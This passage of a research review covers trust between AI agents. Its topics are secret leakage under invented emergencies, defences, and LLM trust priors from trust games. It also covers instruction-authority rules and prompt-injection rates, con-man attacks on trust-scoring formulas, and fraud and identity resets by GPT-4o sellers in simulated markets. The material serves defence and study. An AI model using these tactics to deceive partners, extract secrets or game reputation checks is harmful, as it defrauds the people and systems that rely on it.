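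The over-exposure rate was 0.41 for emergencies and requests outside the agreed task, but 0.20 for openly malicious requests such as impersonation. Drift was also higher for the emergencies, at 0.077 compared with 0.028. An attacker that invents an urgent problem may therefore learn more than one that pretends to be somebody else, especially if the agent holding the secret already trusts it.

### Two defences and their costs

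Xu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the leaks. The first split the sensitive data among several holders, so that a seeker needed pieces from a minimum number of them, such as any two of three, to reconstruct a secret. The holders also cross-checked one another. The second added a guardian agent that coached the holder on confidentiality and reviewed each answer before the holder sent it. The guardian could approve, shorten or block an answer, or ask for verification.

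| Model | Defence | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek | Split data | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek | Guardian | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | Split data | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | Guardian | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Splitting the data reduced drift by about 80% for DeepSeek and 88% for Llama-3-8B, but leaks at low trust became more common. DeepSeek's gap between low and high trust shrank by 20 percentage points, and 9 of those came from leaking more at low trust. Drift falls whenever the three rates move closer together, even if the lowest one rises, so an agent designed only for low drift could end up leaking to everyone.

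Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra messages that the holders exchange. These messages contain no personal data, but the scoring counts them as slight exposure. If this explanation is right, the added leaks do less harm than the original ones.

The guardian lowered DeepSeek's rate at all three trust levels. It lowered Llama-3-8B's rate only at high trust, and at low trust that rate rose from 0.05 to 0.09.

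Whether a defence is worthwhile therefore depends on whom the agent usually deals with. Suppose a Llama-3-8B holder meets only seekers with low or high trust, and every leak does the same harm. Splitting the data then reduces total leaks only if more than 23% of conversations are with highly trusted seekers, and the guardian does so only if more than about 10% are. A holder that trusts almost nobody would leak less without either defence.

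The researchers recommend using both defences together but tested each separately. They also describe the added messages and delay as moderate without giving measurements.

Neither defence is a floor, because holders with high trust still leaked in 36 to 40% of conversations. In the payroll example, a floor could be a program that adds up the salaries and gives the holder only the total. The holder couldn't reveal the names at any trust setting, because it wouldn't have them. Such limits can also vary with trust, as in later proposals in which a system withdraws permissions when trust falls.

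### How much models trust by default

Most agents aren't told how far to trust a partner. For GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen on AgentScope, the leak rate at default trust was closer to the rate at high trust than to the rate at low trust, so telling these models to be suspicious changed their behaviour more than telling them to be trusting. But leaking data is only an indirect sign of trust, and other researchers have measured trust with a game that economists use on people.

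In the *trust game*, one player sends some of their money to another. The experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. If the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled amount, the sender makes a profit.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, used the game to measure how trustworthy 20 language models predict people will be. They showed each model the results of five earlier games and asked what share the next receiver would return. They then used the answer to generate five new results and showed the model those in the next round. After up to 30 rounds, the answers no longer depended on the starting examples and reflected the model's own default prediction.

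People who play the game return 37.2% on average, so a sender who risks $10 gets back $11.16. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human results. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that receivers would return less than people do. The answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around two separate values, as if each model switched between two assumptions about how people behave.

Yan and colleagues also described the sender in different ways, including as a doctor, an AI and several celebrities. GPT-4.1's average prediction of what the sender would get back ranged from 29.8%, which means a loss, to 44.7%. Warmth raised the prediction much more than competence did. GPT-4.1 predicted a return of 18.4% for a sender with neither quality. Competence alone raised that to 20.1%, warmth alone to 34.5% and both together to 44.8%.

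These figures describe how GPT-4.1 expects receivers to treat a sender. They don't show whether a model would believe what another AI agent tells it or give that agent a password. If models also judged their own partners mainly by warmth, a deceptive agent could easily gain their trust by sounding friendly.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) test the question more directly by letting the model send the money itself. They trained some copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented documents describing AI chatbot users as mostly wanting to help others, and other copies on invented documents describing them as mostly exploiting others. Each copy then received $10 and decided how much to send to a person, a chatbot user or an AI agent.

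When there was no record of the other player's behaviour, the copies trained on documents about exploitation expected less money back from all three. The documents were about human users, but they also lowered expectations of AI agents. The difference in the amount sent was smaller for AI agents than for people. A model's default trust in other agents may therefore depend partly on what its training data says about humans. Beliefs about users shifted even when the documents about exploitation made up only 1% of the training text.

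The effect persisted even after the copies saw ten exchanges in which the other player had repaid generously. The copies trained on exploitation then sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to a chatbot user, while those trained on helpfulness sent about $8.60 to either. Yet both groups expected a chatbot user to return about $15 if they sent the full $10. A player who cared only about money would send everything at that rate. The two groups made nearly the same forecast but took very different precautions, so an accurate trust score wouldn't have been enough to make their caution appropriate.

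One group of models also became less cautious after seeing more evidence of exploitation. Both groups sent nothing after three exchanges in which the other player had kept nearly everything, but the copies trained on helpfulness sent $4.30 after ten such exchanges. A beta estimate would have fallen further with each bad result.

The amount that the copies trained on exploitation sent also depended on who or what controlled the return. They sent 8 cents when a person with a record of exploitation decided it, and $7.19 when a random device with the same record did. Another open model, OLMo, showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

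### What developers tell their models

Developers can also write down how their models should treat other agents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, ranks the sources of instructions. The document's fundamental rules come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, then developers, users and default guidelines. Quoted text and messages from tools have no authority, so the model should ignore any instructions in them unless a source with authority has told it otherwise.

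The document defines a tool message as one that a program generates, so a reply from another agent would usually fall into this category. This is a form of fixed caution, because an agent with a long record of good results has no more authority to give instructions than an unknown one. But the user role also serves as a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model, and another agent's message could gain a user's authority if the developer passed it on that way as ordinary text.

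The ranking determines which instructions a model follows, not what it believes. If another agent supplies an invoice total, the model still has to decide whether to check it. In the payroll example, the seeker's request has no authority by itself, but the developer may have told the holder to help colleagues with their budgets. The holder then has to decide how much help that instruction covers.

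In October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the earlier version and found the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three main categories of risk, whereas the 2025 version mentioned it as one cause of misaligned goals. A new rule also forbids models to get round a restriction by delegating. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to see individual salaries shouldn't ask a more trusted colleague to fetch them.

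Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Rules make it easier to predict how a model will treat an unfamiliar agent. An emphasis on character leaves more to the model's judgement, which may help in cases like the warehouse fire but also gives a persuasive partner more opportunity to sway the model.

Written guidance works only to the extent that models follow it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of attacks that try to make a model obey malicious instructions. About 0.05% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when they arrived directly through chat, compared with 3.77% when the instructions were hidden in content that the model processed as an agent, even though such content has no authority under the rules.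 The tests covered external content in general, not specifically messages from other agents. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts.

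## Agents that regain trust between betrayals

A deceptive agent that wants a password may need to betray its partner only once. But agents often deal with each other hundreds of times, and a deceptive agent can then benefit from betraying the same partner repeatedly. After each betrayal, it has to win back the trust it lost, and how long that takes depends on how the partner calculates the deceptive agent's trust score.

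*Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (Salehi-Abari and White, 2009) illustrates the problem with two bakeries, Carol's and Alice's, that buy flour from the same mill. Bob, the mill's manager, delivers 50 kilograms a day to each. After ten good deliveries Carol doubles her order, and Bob sends her poor flour at full price. She goes back to 50 kilograms, Bob behaves well for another ten days, she doubles her order again, and he cheats her again. Alice instead cuts her order to 40 kilograms after the first bad delivery and requires twice as many good deliveries before she will raise it. She cuts it further each time Bob cheats her again, and after five rounds she cancels the contract.

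Salehi-Abari and White call Bob's strategy the *con-man attack*. Computer network researchers call it an *on-off attack*, the name used in *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026).

### Five ways of keeping score

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) defined this strategy precisely in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*. The attacker picks a threshold *T* and behaves honestly until its trust score reaches *T*. Then it betrays its partner once, behaves honestly until the score returns to *T*, and betrays again. They analysed how this works against five methods of scoring direct evidence.

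Yu and Singh's 2000 model gives a stranger a score of 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Each honest deal closes a fixed share, α, of the gap between the score and 1. A negative setting, β, determines the penalty for a betrayal. If α is 0.1 and β is −0.2, an honest deal multiplies the gap by 0.9, and a betrayal by a well-trusted partner divides it by 0.8. A partner with a score of 0.8 therefore drops to 0.75 when it betrays, and three honest deals then raise it to 0.82.

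Regret and FIRE both average a partner's past behaviour, counting an honest deal as 1 and a betrayal as −1. Regret weights each deal by its place in the sequence, so the hundredth counts twice as much as the fiftieth. FIRE instead gives deals less weight as they age. The fourth method is the beta estimate. The fifth, AER, is Salehi-Abari and White's own extension of Yu and Singh's model, and it becomes stricter after each betrayal.

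They grade vulnerability by what the attacker has to know. At the low level, the attack works only against some settings of the model, and the attacker must know them. At the medium level, it works against any settings, but the attacker must still know which ones its victim uses. At the high level, it works even if the attacker doesn't know the settings. The table shows the results for *T* = 0.8, with ranges covering the settings they tested.

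| Model | Honest deals needed to recover from one betrayal | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Singh | 3 to 18 | Medium |
| Regret | At most 9 | High |
| FIRE | 5 to 8 | Medium |
| Beta estimate | 4 | High |
| AER | More after each betrayal | Not vulnerable |

The beta estimate looks weaker than Regret mainly because its scale runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 on Regret's scale corresponds to 0.9 on the beta scale, and recovering to that score also takes nine deals.

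FIRE arguably belongs in the high class too. The faster it forgets, the sooner the attacker recovers trust, but even with very slow forgetting, the attacker never needs more than nine honest deals at this threshold. So an attacker that always makes nine will succeed whatever the setting. The introduction to the full proofs, in Salehi-Abari and White's *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* (2010), lists FIRE among the models that an attacker can exploit without knowing the settings, although the theorem gives it a medium rating.

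The grading leaves out the score at which the victim relaxes, which the attacker needs to know. An attacker that guesses too high makes more honest deals than necessary, while one that guesses too low betrays a partner that is still checking. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) models agents that watch a partner less closely once it has cooperated for long enough. The attackers in its model know exactly when that happens, which the paper describes as the worst case for cooperation.

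### The recovery formula

For the beta estimate, the length of the recovery follows from simple algebra. Let *N* be the denominator of the estimate, which is the total number of outcomes plus 2. When the score is exactly *T*, the numerator must be *T* × *N*. A betrayal adds 1 to the denominator only, and each of the *k* honest deals that follow adds 1 to both. The score is back at *T* when

(*T* × *N* + *k*) / (*N* + 1 + *k*) = *T*.

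Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives *TN* + *k* = *TN* + *T* + *Tk*. The *TN* terms cancel, which leaves

*k* = *T* / (1 − *T*).

Recovery therefore takes 4 honest deals at a threshold of 0.8, 19 at 0.95, and 99 at 0.99, the threshold in the invoice example. Because this number doesn't depend on *N*, the hundredth recovery takes as many honest deals as the first. With a threshold of 0.8, the first betrayal lowers the score to 0.67, but the tenth lowers it only to 0.78.

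Suppose the agent counts each failure *w* times. The betrayal then adds *w* to the denominator instead of 1, and the same steps give *k* = *wT* / (1 − *T*). At a threshold of 0.8, counting each failure three times raises the number of deals needed to recover from 4 to 12, and every later recovery also takes 12. Salehi-Abari and White's 2009 experiments show the same weakness in Yu and Singh's model. They set the penalty at 0.5 and the reward at 0.05, yet an attacker that made 20 honest deals between betrayals still came to look trustworthy. By their later formula, 14 would have been enough.

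A trust threshold in effect allows a fixed rate of betrayal. An agent that relaxes its caution when its trust estimate reaches 0.8 will tolerate one betrayal in every five deals indefinitely, or one in 13 if failures count triple. The unweighted estimate accurately reflects how often the attacker cheats, but the attacker chooses which deals to cheat on.

### When the attack pays

An attacker can keep its trust score high and still earn less than an honest agent would. In Salehi-Abari and White's simulations, the victim copied the attacker's previous move, whatever the trust score was. Their paper *DART* (2010) describes a testbed for such experiments in which, by default, two honest partners earn 3 points each, and an agent that betrays an honest partner earns 5 while the partner gets nothing. Under those rules, the attacker earns 5 points when it betrays and nothing in the next round, when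 the victim retaliates. Each betrayal therefore leaves it one point behind an honest agent, which would have earned 6 over the same two rounds.

*DART* also tightens the definition of vulnerability by requiring that the attacker earn more than honest agents do. The con-man attack can meet this requirement if the stakes vary, because none of the scores records how much money a deal involved. Attackers in online markets exploit this by being honest about cheap goods and cheating on expensive ones.

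Suppose a purchasing agent buys data from many sellers. It pays in advance if a seller's beta estimate is at least 0.8, and otherwise pays on delivery. Most orders are worth $10, but a few are worth $500. A deceptive seller underprices its small orders to attract business and loses $2 on each. After three honest orders, its estimate is 4/5, or 0.8. The seller then takes $500 in advance for a large order and delivers nothing, and its estimate falls to 4/6, or 0.67. Four more small orders, at a total loss of $8, raise the estimate to 8/10, and the seller can cheat again.

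In the buyer's records, four of the last five orders arrived as promised. But those four were worth $40 in total, and the buyer lost $500 on the fifth, about 93% of what it spent on all five.

Stricter settings make each recovery more expensive:

| Threshold | Honest orders to recover | Cost to the attacker | Orders if failures count triple | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | $8 | 12 | $24 |
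| 0.95 | 19 | $38 | 57 | $114 |
| 0.99 | 99 | $198 | 297 | $594 |

Only the strictest combination makes a $500 theft unprofitable, and even then a $1,000 order would make the attack profitable. In general, repeating the attack is profitable when the gain from one betrayal is greater than the cost of one honest deal multiplied by *wT* / (1 − *T*).

The buyer could weight each order by its price, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest. The theft would then count as much as 50 small orders, and the seller would need 200 honest ones to recover. Those would cost it $400, so it would still make $100. Larger thefts would need proportionally longer recoveries, so whether the attack pays would no longer depend on the size of the order. At this threshold, it pays as long as honest trade costs the seller less than 25 cents per dollar of sales. This is a weak defence, since most sellers profit from honest trade.

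A more effective defence is to limit how much the seller can gain from a single betrayal. If the buyer never pays anyone more than $30 in advance, however trustworthy they seem, and uses a threshold of 0.95, the seller has to spend $38 for each chance to steal $30.

The purchasing agent also makes it easy for a distrusted seller to regain trust, because it keeps ordering from that seller and changes only the timing of its payments. *ReDS* (2012) studied a peer-to-peer network in which computers prefer to request data from those with good reputations. An attacker had to either pass up chances to attack while it rebuilt its reputation or keep a low reputation and receive fewer requests. Its probability of being chosen fell and then stayed around 0.32, and the paper concludes that the attack has limited power.

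### Making each recovery longer

AER does what Alice did. After each betrayal it reduces the reward for honest deals and increases the penalty for the next betrayal. It makes both changes before it lowers the score:

- new α = α × (1 − |β|)
- new β = β − γ × (1 + β)

The discount γ (gamma) controls how quickly the penalty grows. Take α = 0.1, β = −0.2 and γ = 0.1, one of the combinations that Salehi-Abari and White simulated. After the first betrayal, α falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and β becomes −0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.28. The betrayal then divides the gap between the score and 1 by 0.72, while each honest deal multiplies the gap by 0.92. The number of deals that undoes the damage is

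ln(1 + β) / ln(1 − α) = ln 0.72 / ln 0.92 ≈ 3.9,

so the attacker needs four. The table continues the calculation, showing the honest deals needed to return to the score held before each betrayal.

| Betrayal | α | β | Honest deals to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.080 | −0.280 | 4 |
| Second | 0.058 | −0.352 | 8 |
| Third | 0.037 | −0.417 | 15 |
| Fourth | 0.022 | −0.475 | 30 |
| Fifth | 0.011 | −0.528 | 66 |
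| Sixth | 0.005 | −0.575 | 159 |

With the same starting values, an agent in Yu and Singh's model would need three honest deals to regain trust after each betrayal. Under AER, each recovery takes about twice as long as the previous one, and this ratio grows.

Salehi-Abari and White proved that each recovery takes longer than the last, so they call AER resistant to the attack. But they don't try to stop the first betrayal, because they think it is too hard to tell whether a cooperative partner will stay that way. AER also forgives, so a patient attacker can always regain trust. If the purchasing agent used AER with these settings, recovering from the sixth betrayal would cost the deceptive seller $318, which is still less than it could steal. Recovering from the seventh would take 419 deals and cost $838, so the seller would give up, having stolen $3,500.

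The proof also assumes that the attacker betrays as soon as it reaches the threshold. An attacker can do better by building up more trust first, while honest deals still raise its score a lot. With the same settings, 41 honest deals in a row raise a newcomer's score to 0.987. Five betrayals in a row then lower it only to 0.80, so a victim that relaxes its precautions at 0.8 has no reason to tighten them during those betrayals. A betrayal widens the gap between the score and 1 by a certain factor, so it barely lowers a score that is almost 1. AER still improves on Yu and Singh's model, which would allow twelve betrayals after the same start.

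A beta estimate with growing penalties copes better with agents that build up trust and then betray it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated language-model agents that could report one another for breaking rules. Some agents filed false reports to get competitors removed, so the researchers gave each reporter a trust score. They compared three penalties, in which a false report counted as much as a true one, three times as much, or three times as much multiplied by the number of false reports so far.

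Under the equal penalty, a reporter needs 10 true reports to offset five false ones and keep its score from ending below its starting value of 2/3. It needs 30 under the triple penalty and 90 under the growing one. To offset ten false reports, it needs 20, 60 and 330. The order of the reports doesn't matter, because the score depends only on the totals. In 10 of 12 simulated settings, the growing penalty was better than the equal one at removing rule-breakers while sparing agents that followed the rules.

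### What honest agents pay

AER doesn't take into account why a deal failed. An honest agent might fail on every fiftieth deal because of a recurring fault. If its partner uses AER with the settings above, the 49 good deals after each of the first four failures more than repair the damage. Repairing the damage from the fifth takes 66 good deals, so from then on the agent loses more trust than it regains. At first nobody would notice, because its score is so close to 1. The score is still 0.85 after the fourteenth failure, but the fifteenth, on deal 750, drops it to 0.11.

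By then α is so small that the agent would need about 27 million good deals to get back to 0.8. A more reliable agent would last longer, but any agent that keeps failing at a constant rate will eventually be unable to recover, because the number of good deals it needs grows without limit while the number it completes between failures stays the same. The con-man attacker can avoid this by stopping its betrayals, but an honest agent can't always prevent further faults.

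In Salehi-Abari and White's 2009 version of AER, honest deals gradually brought α back towards its starting value, although the increased penalty stayed. In the 2010 version, α never rises, and the proof that each recovery takes longer than the last depends on this. A designer who lets agents restore α through honest deals therefore gives up that guarantee.

The growing penalty in Ye and Steinhardt's scheme has the same effect. An honest reporter that is wrong once in every 20 reports falls below its starting score at its sixth mistake and stays below it from the seventh on. However, a low score doesn't remove a reporter, but only gives its future reports less weight. Ye and Steinhardt also tested a rule that removed anyone whose report a checking model rejected. In one social-media setting, that rule caught as many rule-breakers as the scheme by the end but removed about twice the share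 of rule-abiding agents. In one chatbot setting, it did worse than removing agents at random. An unforgiving score is easier on honest agents if it leads to extra checking rather than exclusion.

Another option is to examine the other agent's current work as well as its record. *MiniRep* (2026) does this when it combines answers from several AI agents. On a programming test, it beat the strongest alternative under all four arrangements of attackers that behaved honestly before attacking. An agent can check the current work without deciding whether an earlier failure was a fault or a betrayal.

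### Abandoning a bad record

All these penalties work only if a counterpart has to keep its identity. *DART* explicitly assumes that identities never change and that an outside service verifies them. If an attacker can freely create new identities, it can drop its record and start again as a stranger, a tactic called re-entry.

Under the beta estimate, a stranger needs one fewer honest deal to reach the threshold than a known partner needs to recover from a betrayal. At a threshold of 0.8 that means three instead of four, and at 0.99 it means 98 instead of 99. Triple weighting then adds no protection, because the attacker can take a new name instead of making the 12 deals needed to recover. Under AER with the settings above, a stranger reaches 0.8 after 16 honest deals. The attacker recovers faster under its old name after each of the first three betrayals, but after the fourth a new name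 is faster. The honest agent with the recurring fault has an even stronger reason to change its name, since it would need 16 deals instead of 27 million.

A new identity may still be expensive if customers prefer sellers with long records. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can keep earning from its reputation or sacrifice it for the gain from one fraud. The agent compares that gain with the future income it would lose plus the cost of re-establishing itself. A better reputation raises the income at risk, but it also brings in larger orders, which increase what the agent could steal. The paper then adds a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. A large enough deposit deters fraud even when starting again is cheap, but honest agents also have to tie up money in it, which can reduce the effort they put into their work.

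## Sellers that cheat in simulated marketplaces

The con-man attack works on one partner at a time. A marketplace should be harder to exploit, because buyers can warn one another and switch sellers. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested this with simulated sellers built to defeat five published trust systems. These sellers planned their cheating, using only ordinary honest and dishonest sales, whereas earlier tests had mostly used sellers that cheated at random.

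The market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. Of the sellers, 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random on half their sales, and 250 followed the cheating strategy under test. All sellers of a given product charged the same price, so buyers could not choose between them on price. Buyers paid in advance and learned 14 days later whether the seller had delivered. A seller that cheated on a sale shipped nothing and kept the whole price, while an honest seller kept 25% after paying for the goods.

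Kerr and Cohen made the test easy for the trust systems. Buyers always reported their experiences honestly, and in the systems that used reports, every buyer could see every report. The cheating sellers didn't work together, but they could open new accounts for free and run several at once.

The systems used different evidence. In Tran and Cohen's, buyers learned only from their own purchases. The beta system added up every buyer's reports. TRAVOS also used the beta estimate, but its buyers ignored reports once they had enough experience of their own, and discounted reports from buyers who hadn't yet proved reliable. In Yu and Singh's 2002 model, which is later than the one the con-man attack defeats, buyers also asked others only when their own experience was insufficient. The fifth system, Basic Trunits, required sellers to pledge trust they had already earned.

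### Six ways to cheat

Kerr and Cohen describe six weaknesses that a dishonest seller can exploit:

- *Reputation lag*: feedback takes time to arrive, so a seller can cheat many buyers before the first complaint.
- *Value imbalance*: a seller earns its reputation on cheap goods and cheats on expensive ones.
- *Re-entry*: a seller abandons an account with a bad record and opens another.
- *Initial window*: a buyer who relies on personal experience is unprotected until it has found some honest sellers.
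- *Exit*: a seller that is about to leave has no further use for its reputation.
- *Proliferation*: a seller offers the same product through many accounts.

During the experiments they discovered proliferation, in which one seller runs many accounts. If one honest seller competes with nine accounts that belong to a single rival, and a buyer trusts all ten equally, the rival has a 90% chance of making the sale. Accounts that one party runs but that pose as independent are called *Sybil identities*. The sellers in the proliferation test delivered everything they sold, so they harmed competitors but not buyers. If the rival with nine accounts is a cheat, however, the buyer has only a 10% chance of finding the honest seller, and learns little from being cheated because the cheat can replace the account.

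The table shows a strategic cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, with random cheating for comparison. A figure above 100% means cheating was more profitable than honesty. Kerr and Cohen didn't test the initial window or exit separately.

| Strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
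| Reputation lag | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Value imbalance | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Re-entry | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| Proliferation | 332% | 307% | 318% | 492% | 521% |
| All except proliferation | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

Four of the five systems made random cheating less profitable than honesty, but all five failed against re-entry and proliferation. Tran and Cohen's system did worst against re-entry because each buyer had to learn about each new account on its own.

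Sellers that exploited reputation lag were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then changed accounts. This failed against the beta system and TRAVOS because, by the time the cheats returned under new names, buyers had found reliable sellers and preferred them to strangers. The re-entry cheats were never honest, but they beat both systems by offering every product in the market, including those they couldn't make, which kept buyers from finding the honest sellers.

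The systems reduced the cheats' sales, but not by enough to make cheating less profitable than honesty. Honest sellers were assumed to keep 25 cents of each dollar and cheats to keep all of it, so a seller that always cheated could match an honest seller's profit with a quarter of the sales. Under the beta system, re-entry cheats sold 57% as much as honest sellers and earned more than twice the profit. If honest sellers had kept 50 cents per dollar, the same sales would have earned the cheats only 14% more than honest sellers.

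TRAVOS did worse than the simpler beta system against all these strategies except random cheating. Buyers using TRAVOS needed time to learn which reports to believe, even though every report in this market was true. Once they had enough experience with a seller, they also ignored warnings that it had begun to cheat. Protecting sellers from false accusations can therefore help dishonest ones when such accusations are rare.

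A cheat didn't need to know which system the market used. In the last row of the table, each cheat ran several attacks at once through separate accounts. Accounts whose attacks failed made few sales but cost nothing to keep, so the profit came from the successful attacks. Kerr and Cohen chose the attacks' settings arbitrarily and didn't tune them.

The figures come from one simulation run for each combination, although Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs. Two-thirds of the sellers were dishonest, which made honest ones hard to find. The buyers always paid in advance, so their only precaution was their choice of seller. If they had paid new accounts only on delivery, the re-entry cheats could not have taken their money without delivering.

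### Making sellers pledge their trust

Basic Trunits, a trust system described in Kerr's *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces* (2007), limits how much a seller can steal instead of trying to predict whether it will. The market's operator keeps a balance of trust units, called *trunits*, for each seller. If each trunit covers $5 of sales, a seller with 20 trunits can have at most $100 of sales awaiting feedback. For a $50 sale, the operator sets aside 10 trunits. If the buyer is satisfied, the seller gets them back with a 20% bonus, and its new balance of 22 covers $110. If the buyer complains, the seller loses them, and its remaining 10 trunits cover only $50.

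A seller's trunit balance caps the market's *exposure*, which is the most it could lose to a counterpart at a given level of caution. The cap prevents a seller from exploiting reputation lag within one account, because trunits pledged to one sale can't cover another until the feedback arrives. It also limits value imbalance. A seller that honestly completes five $1 sales pledges one trunit in total and gets back 1.2, enough for a $6 sale but not a $1,000 one. In the simulation, sellers that cheated through value imbalance earned only 35% of an honest seller's profit.

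Kerr also shows why a seller would choose to stay honest. Suppose a seller has 20 trunits, earns the simulation's 25% margin, and always sells as much as its balance allows. If it cheats now, it gets $100 and loses its whole balance. If it stays honest, it earns $25, then $30, $36 and $43.20 as its balance grows. That totals $91 after three rounds and $134.20 after four, so a seller that expects at least four rounds earns more by staying honest.

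Even a seller that intends to cheat gains by waiting. It can earn $25 honestly in this round and steal $120 in the next. The same reasoning applies in every round, so it should keep postponing the theft. In *Towards Provably Secure Trust and Reputation Systems in E-Marketplaces*, Kerr and Cohen (2007) used this argument to prove that rational sellers never cheat under Basic Trunits. The proof assumes that buyers report honestly and that sellers act alone, never buy goods themselves, always have another honest sale ahead of them, and can deliver what they promise at a cost that is a constant share of the price. It also assumes that sellers value future profit as highly as immediate profit, so it may not hold for a seller that urgently needs cash.

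The requirement of endless sales leaves the exit problem unsolved, because a seller with no goods left can use its entire balance to cheat. Kerr warns that this could be worse than under an ordinary reputation system, where buyers would notice the first complaints and stay away.

A seller can also build up more trust than its honest sales require, which Kerr calls *surplus trust*. Suppose the seller above can produce only $100 of goods a round. Its 20 trunits cover those sales, and it earns four more each round. It can use those four to steal $20 every round without reducing its honest sales, which raises its profit from $25 to $45.

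A new seller needs trunits to make sales and needs sales to earn trunits. The operator can give newcomers a starting balance, but a cheat can then spend it, open a new account and receive another. Kerr and Cohen's 2009 simulation gave out such balances, which is why re-entry succeeded against Basic Trunits. Proliferation also did better against that system than against any other, probably because buyers treat all sellers with enough trunits as equally trustworthy and have no reason to prefer an established one.

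Kerr's extension, Commodity Trunits, lets sellers trade their trunits. If a trunit costs $6, the ten trunits needed to steal $50 cost $60, so nobody gains by buying trust to cheat. Sellers who have surplus trust or are leaving the market can make more by selling their trunits than by using them to steal. This works only while the price stays above $5, and every honest sale creates more trunits, which could push the price down.

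Other remedies for re-entry make new identities harder to obtain, and *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such) reviews two. A trusted provider can issue each agent a single permanent identity, or the market can charge a fee to join. The fee has to exceed what a cheat could gain from a new account, and a fee that high may also keep honest newcomers out.

### Language models as sellers

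Kerr and Cohen wrote their cheating strategies by hand. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tested whether language models would exploit the same weaknesses without being told to cheat. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers repeated the simulation five times.

Sellers offered high-quality goods, which cost them $4 and sold for $8, or low-quality goods, which cost $2 and sold for $3. An honest sale therefore made a profit of $4 or $1, but a low-quality item advertised as high quality made $6. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

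Sellers were told that their sole objective was to maximise profit and that they could advertise any quality they liked. Their instructions also listed the profit from passing off low quality as high, so they only had to decide whether to commit a fraud that had already been pointed out to them.

In every round the researchers also interviewed each seller about five of the weaknesses, offering two answers to each question. The sellers didn't remember these interviews.

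| Weakness | Answer that counted as exploiting it | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Sell low quality if this were the final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Reset an identity that has many bad reviews | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Sell low quality while buyers know nothing about the seller | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Act dishonestly until feedback catches up | 16.2% |

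These answers are weak evidence of an intention to cheat. Every seller chose low quality for the final round, but the question was hypothetical, and selling low-quality goods is honest if the seller describes them accurately. Cutting prices isn't fraud either, and these sellers couldn't set their own prices. The re-entry question included the premise that sellers had earned their bad reviews through fraud, whether or not they had. Only the reputation lag question had an explicit plan to act dishonestly as its exploitative answer, and sellers chose that answer least often.

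The sellers' behaviour is better evidence. They advertised an average of 132 low-quality items per run as high quality, or 26% of everything they listed. They also reset their identities about 11 times per run, roughly once per seller. In another set of runs with only a reputation system, 46 of 357 items (13%) were fakes. The amount of cheating therefore varied considerably even when ratings were the only safeguard.

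Sellers that maximized profit would have cheated much more. Buyers had so much money that they bought every item on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller any sales. With an $18 budget, a seller could make $54 a round by passing off nine low-quality items as high quality, compared with $16 by honestly selling four high-quality ones. The GPT-4o sellers gave up much of this profit, perhaps because their instructions said that a better rating might attract more buyers.

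This also means the experiment didn't test whether buyers can protect themselves by following trust scores. A genuine high-quality item was worth $4 more than its price to the buyer, and a fake was worth $4 less, so buying made sense if more than half were genuine. In the second set of runs, about 82% were, so buying every item advertised as high quality gained an average of about $2.60 per item, although avoiding the worst sellers could have gained more.

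### Staking money on a claim

The researchers then added *warrants*. A seller could stake $8 on its claim that an item was high quality. If the claim was false, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge it and receive the $8. A seller caught this way lost $2 on the sale instead of making $6. On a warranted item, cheating pays less than honesty if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. Buyers have good reason to do so, because each successful challenge earns them $7 after the fee.

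With warrants available, fakes fell from 46 to 14 per run. Total seller profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485. Sellers also offered 365 genuine high-quality items, up from 216. A warrant protects the buyer no matter how trustworthy the seller seems, and it works even in the final round, when reputation no longer matters. But warrants were optional, so a seller could still cheat on items without one. The method also needs someone to check whether claims are true, which the simulation did automatically.

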